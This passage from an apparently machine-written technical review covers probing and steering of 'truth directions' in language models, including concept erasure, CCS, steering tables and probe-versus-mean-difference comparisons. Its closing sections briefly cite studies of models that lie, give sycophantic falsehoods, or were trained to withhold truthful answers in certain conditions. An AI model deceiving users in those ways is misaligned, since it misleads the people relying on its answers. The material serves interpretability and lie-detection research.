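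The theorem covers loss, not accuracy, so accuracy can sometimes stay above 50 percent. If 90 percent of true statements score +1 and the rest −9, and false statements have the opposite scores, both averages are 0, but a cut-off at 0 still classifies 90 percent of statements correctly. Roger's fall to 50 percent therefore shows little more than that his data had no such outliers.

Burns also suggested improving CCS without labels by splitting the statements according to the probe's own predictions and using the difference between the two groups' averages as a new direction. In the example, a single coordinate has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the true mean difference, while the new direction's similarity is above 0.999. Real activations, however, have unequal noise and competing features, and if CCS had found one of those features, this step would give a more accurate direction for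 that feature instead of for truth.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

Cho and colleagues found the same drop to chance with misconceptions. After they erased the direction that distinguishes correct answers, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested. They point out that erasing one direction is enough to remove any linear feature with two classes, so the result can't show whether the model's mechanism has one dimension or eight. They call the direction necessary, but the test shows only that it is necessary for linear probes. To learn whether it is necessary for the model, we would have to measure how the model's answers change when the direction is erased.

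Erasure is more informative when it involves several kinds of truth. If definitions, logic and ethics had exactly the same mean-difference direction, erasing it for one of them would make the probes fail for all of them. In erasure tests, Ying and colleagues found that it didn't, but this alone is weak evidence for separate directions, because in the example a 26-degree gap was enough for nearly perfect accuracy.

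The cases where the refitted probes failed to transfer are better evidence, because they show that what remained after ablation did not point in the same direction in every domain. These probes do differ in their predictions, which is what Burns had asked for.

The same study's search for general and specific directions also has this strength. The first general direction correctly classified between 85 percent (logical claims) and 100 percent (insider trading) of examples in each domain, whereas the last four directions fitted to each domain hardly transferred to others. The number of directions doesn't show how many truth features the model has, but the lack of transfer shows that some of the remaining information is specific to one domain.

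### Steering the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses its truth directions when it judges a statement. Their prompt gave two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one. They shifted the activations at the end of that statement, in the layers that their patching experiment had picked out, and recorded D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

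(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

For example, if D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false average to 0.59, the effect is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. The calculation for true statements works the same way in reverse.

None of the directions came from Spanish translations. The "likely" data are nonfactual texts with probable or improbable last words.

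| Fitted to | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |

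Shifting activations along a direction fitted to statements about cities thus almost reverses the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false answers about Spanish words. This is strong evidence that the model uses something shared between the two topics. CCS also found a direction that the model uses, and its effects were no smaller overall than those of logistic regression. Across all the sets of true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark used for fitting, the mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the probes classified the translations about equally well.

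Part of the mean difference's lead comes from the rule for the size of the shift. Each shift had to change its probe's score by as much as moving from the average false statement to the average true one would. The mean-difference shift therefore covers the full distance between the two averages. In the earlier example with a slanted feature, those averages were 2 units apart along the truth axis, and logistic regression had the direction (0.8, −0.6). Its shift under this rule is (1.28, −0.96), which covers only 64 percent of the distance along the truth axis and also moves the activation in an unrelated direction.

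### Why the "likely" direction also works

The mean difference between likely and unlikely text also greatly changed the 13B model's verdicts, though it detects truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and text likelihood are closely correlated for Spanish translations, but they list the result among their open questions.

One possible explanation is that a vector's truth component can be large enough to steer the model but too small, relative to its other components, to classify statements by truth. Suppose the vector is the difference between likely and unlikely texts, which is 2 units on the truth axis and 10 on a likelihood axis, and that statements vary by ±1 on each axis. Adding the vector to a false statement moves it from −1 to +1 on the truth axis, where true statements lie. But when the vector is used to score statements, likelihood has five times as much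 weight as truth, so the vector classifies by likelihood whenever the two disagree.

This would also explain why the direction found by logistic regression on the same texts had almost no effect in the 13B model. The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between likely and unlikely text, but logistic regression keeps what best separates them and can drop the truth component. This explanation doesn't account for why the effect in the 70B model was .68 in one direction and .27 in the other. Removing the truth direction from the "likely" vector and steering with what is left would test it directly.

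A truth vector's effect can also depend on which answer the model already considers more probable. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a fixed vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. On two sets of questions about bias and safety, it favoured whichever answer the model already considered more probable, even when that answer was wrong. Such simple amplification can't explain the results on translations. It would have made a model that labels a false statement FALSE more confident in that label, but the shift moved the model towards TRUE.

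### Separation against effect

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids the problem of unequal shifts. It compares directions at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The directions form a continuous family,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that avoids noisy directions, and a very large one gives the mean difference.

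The experiment tested truthfulness (on TruthfulQA) and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

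The length of the shift therefore does not fully explain why the mean difference steers better. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar earlier result from Li and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the mean difference clearly beat both logistic regression and CCS when they steered individual attention heads towards truthful answers.

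Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer a reason that involves variance directly. They study linear regression on a numerical target, where the weight that a probe gives to each principal component is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, components with very small variance can get large weights by chance. For example, with 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, while a useful component with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets only 0.5.

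In an experiment on Llama-2-7B, probes were trained to predict a person's birth year, and the component of the activations along a probe's direction was swapped between two people. With the unpenalised probe, the error in the model's answer was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained to change the output reduced it to 6.4. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the penalised and output-trained directions also had far more variance than the unpenalised one. In these two cases, then, the models used fairly prominent directions. However, the Llama experiment tested birth year rather than truth, and the penalised probe was chosen for its effect on the output.

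A direction that separates classes well may have little effect on the model's behaviour, even if it is a mean difference. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the mean-difference direction separated the classes best but raised the rate of the target behaviour only from 13.2 to 15.6 percent. The average of four separate probes raised it to 53 percent.

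### Judging statements and producing answers

Steering has its largest effects when the model only has to judge a statement. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that mean-difference vectors switched the label between true and false in almost all cases, except in Qwen. These results are for the most effective layer and steering strength.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions by their effect alone. They trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions so that adding one made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and ablating it made the model answer "No" to true ones. They also trained the directions to leave replies to ordinary instructions unchanged. They then sampled random mixtures of the directions in each set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mixtures switched 100 percent of answers for every set size, while in Gemma-2-2B the rate fell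 from 100 percent for one direction to 27 percent for five.

Unlike Roger's test, this one changes what the model does. But the training rewards any direction that favours "Yes" over "No", whether or not it represents truth. Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish a truth direction from one that only favours "Yes", because a truth direction should then push the answer the other way. Five successful directions also don't imply five truth features, since several directions can each have a component along the same axis.

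The effects are much smaller when models have to supply an answer. Cho and colleagues added their probe's direction at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA. The error rate was 61 percent with the strongest push towards falsehood and 52 percent with the strongest push towards truth. Random directions changed the rate by less than one point, so the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

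Ying and colleagues compared their general and domain-specific directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For about 1,000 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average (about 5 percent in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about 7 percent). The changes were largest where the correct answer was already much more probable and almost absent where the wrong one was more probable.

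Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the output. That is possible, but the general direction was fitted partly to sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to those lies did even more harm. Both kinds of direction also came from probes built for detection, which often steer poorly. The transfer from cities to Spanish words shows that at least one direction shared by different topics affects a model's verdicts.

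Steering along correctness directions has not reliably improved performance on reasoning problems. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that steering turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, with no consistent gain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's own weights and the mean difference, none of which consistently changed the success rate. Correcting a reasoning mistake may require a different calculation, which a shift along one direction can't supply.

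Null results can also come from the design of the test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but shifting activations slightly along the probe's direction never made the model answer truthfully in the conditions where it had learned not to. The model gave no truthful answers in those conditions before steering either, so the test could have detected only an increase. The shifts were at most 8.6 percent of the typical length of an activation, and larger ones might have been needed.
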